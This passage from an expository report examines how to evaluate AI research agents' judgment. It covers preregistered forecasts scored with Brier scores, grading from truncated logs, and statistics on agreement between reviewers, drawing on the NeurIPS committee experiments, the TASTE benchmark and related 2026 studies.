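Some cases may also have been impossible to settle at the time. For 112 research questions, Pan and colleagues had a model label how much of the future someone would need to see to tell which direction was better. It labeled 63 as clear from the earlier record and 49 as needing at least one later observation. If the 248 cases split the same way, a perfect reader who guessed on the unclear ones would score about 78%. Sun and colleagues reviewed the evidence available at each cut, so their share of unclear cases is probably smaller, but 100% may still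 not be realistic.

A score of 73.4% on a choice between two plans is also less impressive than it sounds, because readers would get it by knowing the answer in 47% of cases and guessing at random in the rest. A second independent reader for each case would help to explain the misses. If the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 18 of the 248 cases. If both missed many more, that would suggest that the shared misses were unusually hard cases, had a faulty answer key or lacked the evidence to decide. Outside experts could then examine those cases one by one.

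The result shows that people can learn enough from a truncated record of an unfamiliar project to do clearly better than chance, but it doesn't justify treating one reader's verdict on a single decision as final.

### Commitments registered in advance

Agents can also *register* their decisions, which means writing down what they will test and what they expect before they run anything. The reviewer can then grade a plan that the agent had no chance to rewrite to fit the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is especially important when extra runs cost almost nothing, because researchers can try many combinations of prompts, models and settings and report only those that worked.

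In rTaste, Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Each model worked on each paper once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies, and proposed five small experiments each time. This produced 415 experiments, after one provider refused some requests. For each experiment, the agent registered a hypothesis, a method and one event, such as a gain above a certain threshold. It then stated the probability that each event would occur and ranked its five experiments.

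A separate model attempted all 415 experiments, including those the agents had ranked last, and 412 produced a result. Researchers rarely find out what their rejected ideas would have shown. Three auditors, language models standing in for experts, judged whether each finished experiment was sound and valuable. Before the experiments ran, two novelty judges, also language models, had searched for earlier work to decide whether each one was new. Of the experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new.

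Nobody needs to grade forecasts by opinion. Kanke used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for forecasts based only on how often events had occurred for the other papers. But they did no measurably better than a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the registrations.

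Agents can improve their Brier scores by choosing predictable events, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.120 and Claude Fable 5.1's 0.222 overstates the difference in their foresight. Only 20% of Astra's events occurred, and an agent that answered 20% every time would have scored 0.16. Fable's events occurred 55% of the time, and an agent that always answered 55% would have scored about 0.25. Astra beat this baseline by 0.04, and Fable beat its own by about 0.03.

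The agent's rankings were weaker evidence of taste. The experiment it ranked first was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written first was their favourite about as often.

### When an experiment misses its threshold

The auditors considered 369 experiments sound, and 234 of them missed their thresholds. In a later review, models rated the evidence informative in half of those 234, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. They rated the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that met their thresholds.

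The hypothetical medical-questions project shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent registers that worked explanations will raise accuracy by more than 2 points, and that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must clear this threshold. All three of these results would miss it:

| Questions per model | Measured gain | 95% interval | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 4.0 points | 1.2 to 6.8 | Explanations probably help, though perhaps by less than 2 points. |
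| 2,300 | −0.5 points | −3.3 to 2.3 | A gain of 4 points is very unlikely. |
| 200 | −0.5 points | −10.1 to 9.1 | The test says almost nothing about a 4-point gain. |

The first two experiments were good, and the agent should react to them in nearly opposite ways, but a reviewer who looked only at the threshold would call all three failures. It would help if agents also registered how they would interpret each possible result. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* does this for its forecasts by fixing three interpretations in advance, one of which is that all its earlier findings were an artefact.

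A registration already stops before the result, so it suits two-pass grading. But in Kanke's later review, the reviewing models received the plan and the results together, with an instruction to judge the idea as they would have before the run. Fischhoff's students couldn't follow an instruction like that, and nobody has shown that these models can. Sending the plan first and the results in a second message would have avoided the problem.

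### Grading how an agent adapts

Both remedies focus on the moment an agent makes a choice, but much of research judgment is in how the agent responds to a surprise. Kanke's agents never saw their results, so the study can't show whether they would have repaired a broken test or dropped a bad idea. Kanke suggests a future study that gives agents a fixed budget and lets them change their plans after the first results.

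Events can also turn out in ways an advance plan doesn't cover. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project whose team had sealed a contingency plan in case its main test couldn't be evaluated. The test worked and returned a clear "No-Go", which the plan didn't cover. The team stopped and recorded that it needed a new decision, rather than applying the plan to a case it wasn't written for. A reviewer who graded only the sealed plan would give the team no credit for stopping to decide again.

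Reviewers can recover some of this by cutting the log at several points and grading the agent only on what it knew at each one. In the medical-questions project, the first cut would come just before the 200-question test, and the reviewer would grade the size of the test. The second would come after the scores of 60.5% and 61% but before the agent drops worked explanations. The agent knew the scores by then, so the reviewer should use them to grade its reaction. Further cuts at the end of each day would let the reviewer judge whether the agent should have returned to worked explanations.

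By the later cuts, the reviewer knows how the earlier decisions turned out and may have formed a low opinion of the agent. Assigning different reviewers to different cuts would prevent this, but each would have to read the log from the beginning.

Grading from a truncated record can also be unfair to an early choice that makes sense only as part of a longer plan that the agent never wrote down. Training a deliberately poor model may look like a waste of a day until the agent uses it, two days later, to check that its test can detect a real difference. The reviewer would be right to raise the grade on the second pass only if it seems from the log that the agent had intended this use from the start, rather than come across it by luck.

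## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two experts can read the same truncated record and grade the agent's next decision differently. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several reviewers grade the same items independently. *Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same grade. It is easy to understand but doesn't account for chance. Two reviewers who graded decisions as sound or unsound by tossing coins would agree half the time on average.

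*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer assigned their usual mix of grades at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. It suits two reviewers who sort every item into categories, such as sound and unsound. For grades from 0 to 3, a weighted version counts a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3.

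*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of reviewers, for categories or numbers, and when reviewers skip items. This makes it a good choice when a large pool of reviewers is grading agents' decisions and each reviewer reads only a few logs.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, suits numerical scores for whole projects. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the projects:

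ICC = V_projects / (V_projects + V_reviewers + V_residual)

V_reviewers is the variance due to some reviewers being harsher than others. V_residual is the remaining variance, mostly from differences of opinion about particular projects. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimated these three variances as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 for scores of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, so the ICC is 1.28/2.79 = 0.46. Correcting the scores for harshness removes the 0.24 and raises the ICC to 0.50.

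A low intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can mean that the reviewers are erratic or that the projects are too similar to tell apart. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts scored the work of agents with and without an added set of skills, and the ICC for a single rating was −0.15. The experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point gap between the two kinds of agent.

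### When nearly every decision is sound

Most decisions in a long run are sound, which can make kappa very low even when percent agreement is high. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 decisions and agree on 86 of them:

| | Each reviewer calls 90 sound | Each reviewer calls 50 sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 83 | 43 |
| Both say unsound | 3 | 43 |
| They disagree | 14 | 14 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
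| Kappa | (0.86 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.22 | (0.86 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.72 |

The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the reviewers disagree about which decisions are unsound, and those are the decisions a developer would want to know about. When one reviewer calls ten decisions unsound, the other agrees about only three of them.

Real experts have produced almost the same figures. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists judged each of 908 criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues preferred another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82. AC1 assumes much less chance agreement than kappa does when one verdict dominates, and in the invented example with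 90 sound decisions it would be 0.83. But AC1 can be high even when reviewers are careless. Two people who each labeled a random 90% of decisions as sound, without reading anything, would agree 82% of the time and get an AC1 of 0.78.

A majority among three reviewers can also overstate how much they agree, because at least two of them will always give the same answer to a question with only two possible answers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about cancer papers, but alpha, which the paper treats as too sensitive to a single differing answer, was 0.34.

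Kappa is also imprecise when few decisions are unsound. *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope images, compared a model judge with a cell biologist. They agreed on 97% of the critical items, but kappa was 0.52 because the biologist failed only 8 of the 221 items and the judge failed only four of those. In the audit of RSI-Prime, two annotators agreed 99.5% of the time on whether a record identified a decision properly, and Zheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83. These figures are consistent with both annotators rejecting five of the 400 records and disagreeing on two others. If they had also disagreed on two of those five, kappa would have been about 0.6.

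It helps to publish the counts and report agreement separately for each verdict. In the invented example with 90 sound decisions, the two reviewers agree on 92% of their "sound" verdicts and 30% of their "unsound" ones. Researchers could also add more suspect decisions to the sample, but the resulting kappa would apply to that sample and not to ordinary logs.

### Agreeing on where the decisions are

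Reviewers may agree about quality but disagree about which decisions to grade. Suppose two reviewers each mark ten decisions in a log of 300 messages, and six of them match. If they give those six the same grades, their agreement on quality is 100%, but only one reviewer has graded the other eight of the fourteen marked decisions. Measuring agreement across all messages would hide this, because the reviewers agree on whether to mark 292 of the 300, mostly by skipping the same routine ones. The overlap between their marked decisions, 6/14 or 43%, is more informative.

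Reviewers can often disagree about where an error occurred, even when each is looking for just one step. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 graduate students in computer science read failed agent runs that averaged 156 steps and find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. In 310 comparisons between two students, they picked the same step 40.3% of the time, came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. They agreed more often, 66.1% of the time, on which part of the agent system was responsible.

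These runs covered tasks such as coding and travel planning. Research errors may be harder to locate, since there are often several points where a bad project could plausibly have gone wrong. In the medical-questions project, three reviewers with much the same objection might each mark a different point: the choice of a 200-question test, the decision to drop worked explanations, or the failure to return to them on day three.

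In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three annotators where someone should have interrupted an agent during a 56-action coding run. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was on all three lists. Alpha for location was 0.047, barely above chance. One run is too little to generalise from, but it shows that people using the same rubric can disagree widely.

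Some agreement figures don't measure whether reviewers marked the same passages. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) uses three language models as annotators and compares their labels only on passages that all three marked. On one set of logs, the models reached a kappa of 0.76 for the general type of action and 0.71 for more detailed types.

Researchers could measure agreement between expert reviewers in two rounds. Reviewers would first mark decision points independently, and the researchers would report how much the marks overlap. The researchers would then settle on a common list of decisions, and every reviewer would grade each one.

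### The NeurIPS committee experiments

The best evidence on how much machine learning experts agree comes from two NeurIPS experiments. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers chose about 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
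|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee would reverse | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if NeurIPS had repeated the process with other reviewers. The 23.0% for 2021 slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

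The committees agreed even less about the best work. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If experts are similarly inconsistent about outstanding research decisions, a review of agents will distinguish bad decisions from adequate ones more reliably than adequate ones from outstanding ones.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the split papers to explain the split decisions. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Reviewers of a long log could easily split because one of them found a problem the other missed,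 and then searching the log more thoroughly would help more than improving the rubric.

Individual reviewers would probably agree less than committees, which combine several opinions. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, in reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers put two papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

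### How many reviewers a score needs

Averaging several reviewers' scores gives a more reliable result, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the improvement:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer's score and r_k is the reliability of the average of k reviewers. With r = 0.3, the results are:

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average |
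|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.9/1.6 = 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 3/3.7 = 0.81 |

Nine reviewers would just miss 0.8, a common target for reliability.

A single-reviewer reliability of 0.3 is realistic for machine learning papers. In 2014, the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.55. If each average came from three reviewers, the formula implies a single-reviewer reliability of 0.29. In 2021, the correlation before discussion was 0.575. Huang (2026) works out in *The Review Lottery* that papers usually had four reviewers that year, which implies a reliability of about 0.25.

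Other estimates of reliability are higher, though the comparison between separate committees is safer. Cortes and Lawrence's variances gave 0.50 after the correction for harshness, but three reviewers with that reliability should produce averages that correlate at 0.75, well above the 0.55 in the experiment. Huang estimates 0.38 to 0.58 from nine years of reviews for ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Those scores date from after reviewers had seen each other's opinions, so some of the agreement may come from influence.

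Ten reviewers for every project will rarely be practical. A team that only wants to compare two agents can also reduce the error by giving each agent more projects, with one or two reviewers per project.

### Experts grading long AI outputs

Experts agree only modestly about long AI-written reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank three reports on the same computer science question, each from a different AI system. Two experts ranked each set, and they gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. If one expert ranked a pair as tied and the other preferred one report, that counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% when such cases get half credit, but half credit on the remaining 45% could raise it to 77.5% at most, so the calculation must differ in some other way.

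In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 paid participants with graduate degrees compared ten pairs of reports on research carried out by AI. Two participants agreed about which report was better 58% of the time.

Agreement depends partly on which reports the experts compare. When Hwang and colleagues kept only one strong, one middling and one weak system, the experts agreed substantially more often. A study that compares a good agent with a poor one will therefore make its reviewers look more reliable than they would be on two agents of similar quality.

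Percent agreement also depends on the type of question. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but on its importance, which had three levels, only 59.9% of the time. The kappas were almost equal, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for importance, so much of the gap in percent agreement comes from the difference in how often reviewers would agree by chance.

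Hwang and colleagues also compared experts' judgments with a model judge's scores for how completely a report answered the question. The scores matched the experts' overall preference in 25.0% of pairs and the same experts' direct grades for completeness in 58.3%. Overall rankings are therefore a poor check on grades for a single criterion, but using separate criteria took longer, at about 90 minutes per comparison instead of 45 to 50.

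Experts with deeper knowledge of a question didn't agree with the model more often. The model's overall score matched the preferences of near-experts, who judged questions near their field, in 65.0% of 60 pairs. It matched those of deep experts, who judged questions they had written themselves, in 57.3% of 75 pairs. With so few pairs, this gap could easily be due to chance. Only one expert judged each question, so these tests don't show whether deep experts agree more with each other. In a follow-up on passages where experts and the model disagreed about relevance, near-experts switched to the model's answer more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective.

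Many studies of agents' work can't measure agreement between experts because only one expert reviews each piece of work. In *Into the Unknown*, the author of each original paper judged three anonymous AI-written follow-ups. *RIDAR* (2026), a study of integrity violations by research agents, assigned each research trajectory to the annotator who had supplied the source paper. Both designs give each project a knowledgeable reviewer.

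### Training, discussion and adjudication

Training can raise agreement by helping reviewers notice the same evidence and understand the rules in the same way, but it can also teach them to give the answers that the trainer or the group prefers. To tell these effects apart, researchers could train two groups separately and then test everyone on new decisions. Members of different groups should agree more than before if training has improved their judgment, whereas a rise in agreement only within each group would mean that reviewers have learned to conform.

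The 2021 NeurIPS experiment comes close to such a test for discussion. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after reviewers had read the authors' replies and talked. Kargaran and colleagues, cited by Huang, report that disagreement among an ICLR paper's own reviewers falls by 9 to 10% after the authors reply. These results suggest that discussion mostly increases agreement among people who talk to each other. The NeurIPS comparison is imperfect because some authors wrote detailed replies only to the committee that had given them higher scores.

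Clear instructions fix misunderstandings, but annotators can still disagree after receiving them. One of Modgil's annotators at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, apparently thinking the task was to label each action's type. After a clearer brief, that annotator flagged 15, but the three annotators still agreed barely more than chance. Zhang and colleagues used a calibration round on 100 trajectories to improve how annotators searched the logs and recorded evidence. Afterwards, the students picked the same step only 40.3% of the time, though nobody had measured their agreement before the round.

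A calibration test with a pass mark works best when the questions have right answers. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of security research, 32 annotators each had to score 95% on 100 practice items before they classified papers. They all passed, and pairs of annotators then agreed on 89.8% of the main classifications, with a kappa of 0.87. There was no untrained group to compare them with, so we don't know how much the test improved agreement. When reviewers assess an agent's research judgment, the answer key would often be one senior person's opinion, and a 95% pass mark would select people who could imitate it. A fairer test would use clear-cut cases, such as a conclusion that contradicts the agent's own table.

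Feedback during the real grading is riskier. *RIDAR* reviewed every annotation and returned some for revision. This may have corrected mistakes, but the final annotations can't count as independent of the research team's views.

*Adjudication* settles disagreements by discussion or by a further reviewer, which produces a single grade. It can't raise the reliability of the original reviewers. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked about 8,800 small units across 20 research trajectories. Their kappa was 0.83 when they worked alone and 1.0 after they had discussed every disagreement. Only the 0.83 measures how well they agreed as independent reviewers, because they reached 1.0 by settling their differences.

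*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) sets out a sensible order. The researchers fix the definitions before sampling, and two experts then grade independently, quoting the message that supports each grade. The researchers record the agreement before a third expert reads both explanations and settles the differences. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which grades coding agents, also reports how often reviewers match each other separately from how often they match the adjudicated answer. A reviewer whose own grade helped produce that answer is more likely to match it.

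### When reviewers share a bias

High agreement can come from a shared influence on the reviewers. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people annotated each failed run of a coding agent and reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. But both started from the same draft annotation by Claude Opus 4.6. If the draft was wrong in a plausible way, both may have missed the error. The team could have checked for this by having people annotate a sample of runs without a draft.

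Knowing the outcome may have a similar effect. The reviewers in Cooper's account, for example, agreed more about care that ended in permanent injury. In a simpler example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted papers according to their number of references would be consistent but not correct. Cortes and Lawrence also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the scores of accepted papers and their later citations. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, so this isn't strong evidence that the reviewers were wrong.

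Language models are particularly likely to share errors. Kim and colleagues compared the individual points made by pairs of reviewers of the same paper, and found the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons between two AI reviewers and about 3% between two human reviewers. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of models can be significantly more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, but two runs of one model could agree by repeating the same mistake.

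Averaging more reviewers' scores doesn't remove a bias they share. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't account for such a bias because it assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If ten experts all overrate familiar methods, their average score will be very stable but still too high for work that uses those methods.

One way to detect such a bias is to include a few decisions with a known answer. The 200-question test in the medical-questions project would work, because it was clearly too small for its purpose. Reviewers who all called it adequate would be wrong despite agreeing perfectly.

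## Why experts disagree about research directions

In the medical-questions project, the 200-question test was too small for its purpose. Reviewers can settle any disagreement about that with arithmetic, but they can't calculate whether the agent should have started with worked explanations. One expert might call that a promising first idea, while another might call it a familiar trick and say that a good researcher would have looked for better medical text. Experts could disagree in this way for two different reasons.

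The disagreement may be noise. Experts may broadly share an idea of good research but read quickly, miss things and weigh points differently from day to day. An expert who gives a proposal 2 out of 5 today might give it 4 next week. If so, a single score deserves little weight, but the average of many comes close to what every expert would conclude with enough time and care.

Experts may also hold stable views that differ. One thinks a field should check the basics first, while another thinks only bold ideas are worth pursuing. This disagreement may benefit a research community, because people who ranked projects identically would all work on the same few. If five experts give a proposal a 5 and another five give it a 1, its average is 3, the same as a proposal that all ten find ordinary. Anyone who sees only the averages will miss that five experts would gladly drop other work for the first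 proposal.

A team reviewing an agent should hire more reviewers or give them more time if the disagreement is noise. But if the reviewers' tastes differ, adding more of them won't settle whose priorities the agent should follow, so the team has to decide that itself.

### Four sources of variation in a rating

The two explanations become easier to test if we split the variance of a rating into four parts:

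V_rating = V_proposal + V_reviewer + V_preference + V_occasion

V_proposal comes from differences between proposals that reviewers agree on, and V_reviewer comes from some reviewers being more lenient than others. V_preference comes from a reviewer's lasting like or dislike of particular proposals, apart from their general leniency. V_occasion comes from differences in how the same reviewer would rate the same proposal afresh on another day. The residual variance in the formula for the intraclass correlation combines V_preference and V_occasion.

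If each reviewer rates each proposal only once, nobody can separate those two parts. Suppose that two reviewers rate four proposals in March, and that Reviewer 1 rates them again in June without looking at the earlier scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1, March | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Reviewer 2, March | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewer 1, June, with a stable preference | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
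| Reviewer 1, June, with noisy ratings | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In March, the reviewers agree about A and D and disagree about B and C, which fits a lasting difference of opinion and noise equally well. If Reviewer 1 gives the same four scores again in June, the March scores probably reflected a lasting opinion. In the noisy case, Reviewer 1 repeats only two of the four scores, which is no better than Reviewer 1's agreement with Reviewer 2.

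In a larger study, researchers can estimate the parts from two correlations. The correlation between two reviewers is V_proposal divided by V_rating. The correlation between one reviewer's ratings on two occasions is (V_proposal + V_reviewer + V_preference) divided by V_rating. Here are two invented cases, each with a total variance of 1:

| | Stable tastes | Noisy reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| V_proposal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
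| V_reviewer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| V_preference | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| V_occasion | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between two reviewers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correlation between one reviewer's two ratings | 0.9 | 0.5 |

By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten reviewers is also equally reliable in both cases, so adding reviewers can't show which explanation is right. Fifty repeated ratings would be enough to tell, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.83 to 0.94 in the first case and from about 0.26 to 0.68 in the second.

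Reviewers may remember their earlier scores, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Waiting several weeks and mixing old proposals with new ones would help. Consistent scores can also be wrong, because a reviewer who misunderstands a method the first time may well misunderstand it again.

### How safety researchers rated proposals

For *TASTE*, Anthropic's benchmark of research taste, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers rated each of the 135 proposals, working alone at first. They gave each an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and said whether their confidence in each set of three was weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements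 in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the scores of the other pair of researchers, who hadn't taken part in that discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
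| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better barely more often than they would have by chance. One likely reason is that the proposals were similar. They all came from the same model and had passed the same quality checks, and 72% of the overall scores were 2 or 3.

After discussion, the researchers' agreement with outsiders fell slightly overall. It rose only where they reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and that rise could be chance because there were so few comparisons. If discussion mainly corrected errors, agreement should have risen throughout. Talking to a colleague may have taught the researchers when to trust their judgment more than it improved that judgment.

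TASTE doesn't show how often a researcher would give the same proposal the same score twice. The researchers scored most proposals twice, but they heard a colleague's arguments before the second scoring, so a changed score could be due to noise or persuasion.

Baig and colleagues also averaged each strong-confidence score from before the discussion with the discussion partner's score. This didn't improve agreement with outsiders (57%, against 59% without averaging), but the test was too weak to show whether noise explains the disagreement. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, averaging the scores of two equally reliable reviewers should raise agreement from 59% to only about 61%, and the 57% figure comes from just 44 comparisons. Stable tastes would predict the same small rise.

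The recorded discussions are more informative. Claude Fable 5 summarised them and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of this table adds what might settle each kind:

| Main cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
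| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| They expected different facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | An experiment |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| Other | 19% | |

Misreading and confusing text accounted for 23% of the disagreements, and these fit well with the explanation that disagreement is noise. Another 44% came from differing expectations or priorities, and those disagreements are more likely to last. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another plan. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

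These shares are rough because they come from a language model's reading of the transcripts. They also can't replace repeated ratings, since a researcher might argue well for a preference today and hold a different one next month. But they make it hard to believe that all the disagreement is noise.

### Panels of students and editors

Graduate students also often disagreed about research proposals in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Three students who had reviewed for conferences judged each of 120 pairs of proposals, choosing one proposal or a tie on soundness, excitement and overall quality. In 60 pairs, one proposal came from a specially trained model and the other from a published human paper. All three judges agreed on only 5 to 12% of these pairs, depending on the criterion. The other 60 pairs compared proposals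 from the trained model and an untrained version of it, and all three judges agreed on 26.7 to 31.7% of them.

On the close comparisons, the judges were unanimous no more often than three people choosing at random among three options, who would all agree 3 × (1/3)³ = 11% of the time. Even the higher figures include some agreement by chance. If each judge independently preferred the trained model 60% of the time, preferred the other model 25% of the time and called a tie the remaining 15%, they would be unanimous in about 23% of pairs.

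The trained model won 25 of the close comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10 by majority vote on overall quality. The proposals may have been equally good, or judges with opposite tastes may have cast votes that cancelled out. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the votes can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

Experienced editors also have difficulty judging research pitches. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) gave short pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management research. Each pitch summarised the question and theory of a published article, and the editors placed it in one of four tiers based on the journal's prestige. They made 384 ratings of 120 pitches. Excluding ties, their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement among raters was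 barely above chance, both in this panel and in a larger one of junior researchers (Fleiss' kappa of 0.03 to 0.05).

The editors may have shared some sense of quality despite agreement this low. Suppose that each editor picks the right tier 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong tiers at random. Two editors would then agree on 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28% of pitches, and kappa would be 0.04. Editors who make independent mistakes can therefore have a good deal of knowledge in common and still agree little more often than chance, which is the best argument for averaging their ratings.

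Gong, Li and Zhou also favour the noise explanation. They argue that individual reviewers are unreliable, but that a field's many publication decisions together form a consistent signal. A small language model they trained on past journal placements scored 59.2% on the same pitches. The text therefore contained more information about journal tier than the editors' vote had captured.

However, journal tier is a proxy for quality, as the researchers acknowledge. It also reflects methods and results, which the pitches left out. An editor who sincerely prefers more unusual work than the top journals publish would be marked wrong, however consistent that preference is. The test therefore measures how well editors predict the outcome of the existing system. It can't show whether those who disagree with the system have worse taste.

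Experts agree more closely on some other questions. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) had people rate critiques of arguments. On the paper's own error measure, raters' final scores were 0.058 to 0.069 away from the average on the full set of test items, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Raters couldn't see each other's scores in the first round, but they may have adjusted to each other before giving their final scores, which may explain some of the agreement. It may also be easier to agree on whether a criticism works than on which project to pursue for the next six months.

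Researchers have come closer to testing the stability of these choices in language models than in people. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models the results of a project and two possible next steps, one of them recommended by the project's authors. They asked about each of 80 pairs twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. A model that chose at random would have changed its choice in half of the pairs. The models changed theirs in 12.5 to 28.7% of pairs, and in 15 to 36.2% they chose the step that the project's authors had not recommended both times.

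Much of the models' disagreement with the authors therefore persisted when the order changed, although the models ran at a setting that minimises randomness, which makes them look more consistent. In a pilot, ten people tried some of the same pairs, and 61% of their choices matched the authors' recommendation. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so the other 39% could reflect stable preferences or noise.

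### Keeping only the agreed cases

Many teams that build benchmarks handle expert disagreement by keeping only the items on which experts agree. TASTE does this indirectly. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher, after discussion, reported strong confidence in both scores and scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No other researcher had to agree, but Baig and colleagues had found that confidence and large score gaps made agreement more likely. After they limited each proposal to ten pairs, 92 pairs remained.

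They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the answers. Often no single outside researcher had rated both proposals in a pair from different questions, so for these pairs they compared scores that could come from different people. Agreement was 83% among the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had rated both proposals, and about 70% on the 52 pairs that included none of the four most frequent proposals.

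If noise explains the disagreement, the filter makes it much easier to tell good judges from bad ones with the benchmark. Suppose that each pair has a truly better proposal and that every researcher independently picks it with the same probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% implies that q is about 0.62, so a perfect judge would match only 62% of the unfiltered answers. After filtering, agreement of 77% implies that q is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match 87%.

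The models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5). Baig and colleagues count only Fable as better than chance, and by a narrow margin. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, which the instructions had told everyone to ignore. When the question was shown, Fable chose correctly in 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question.

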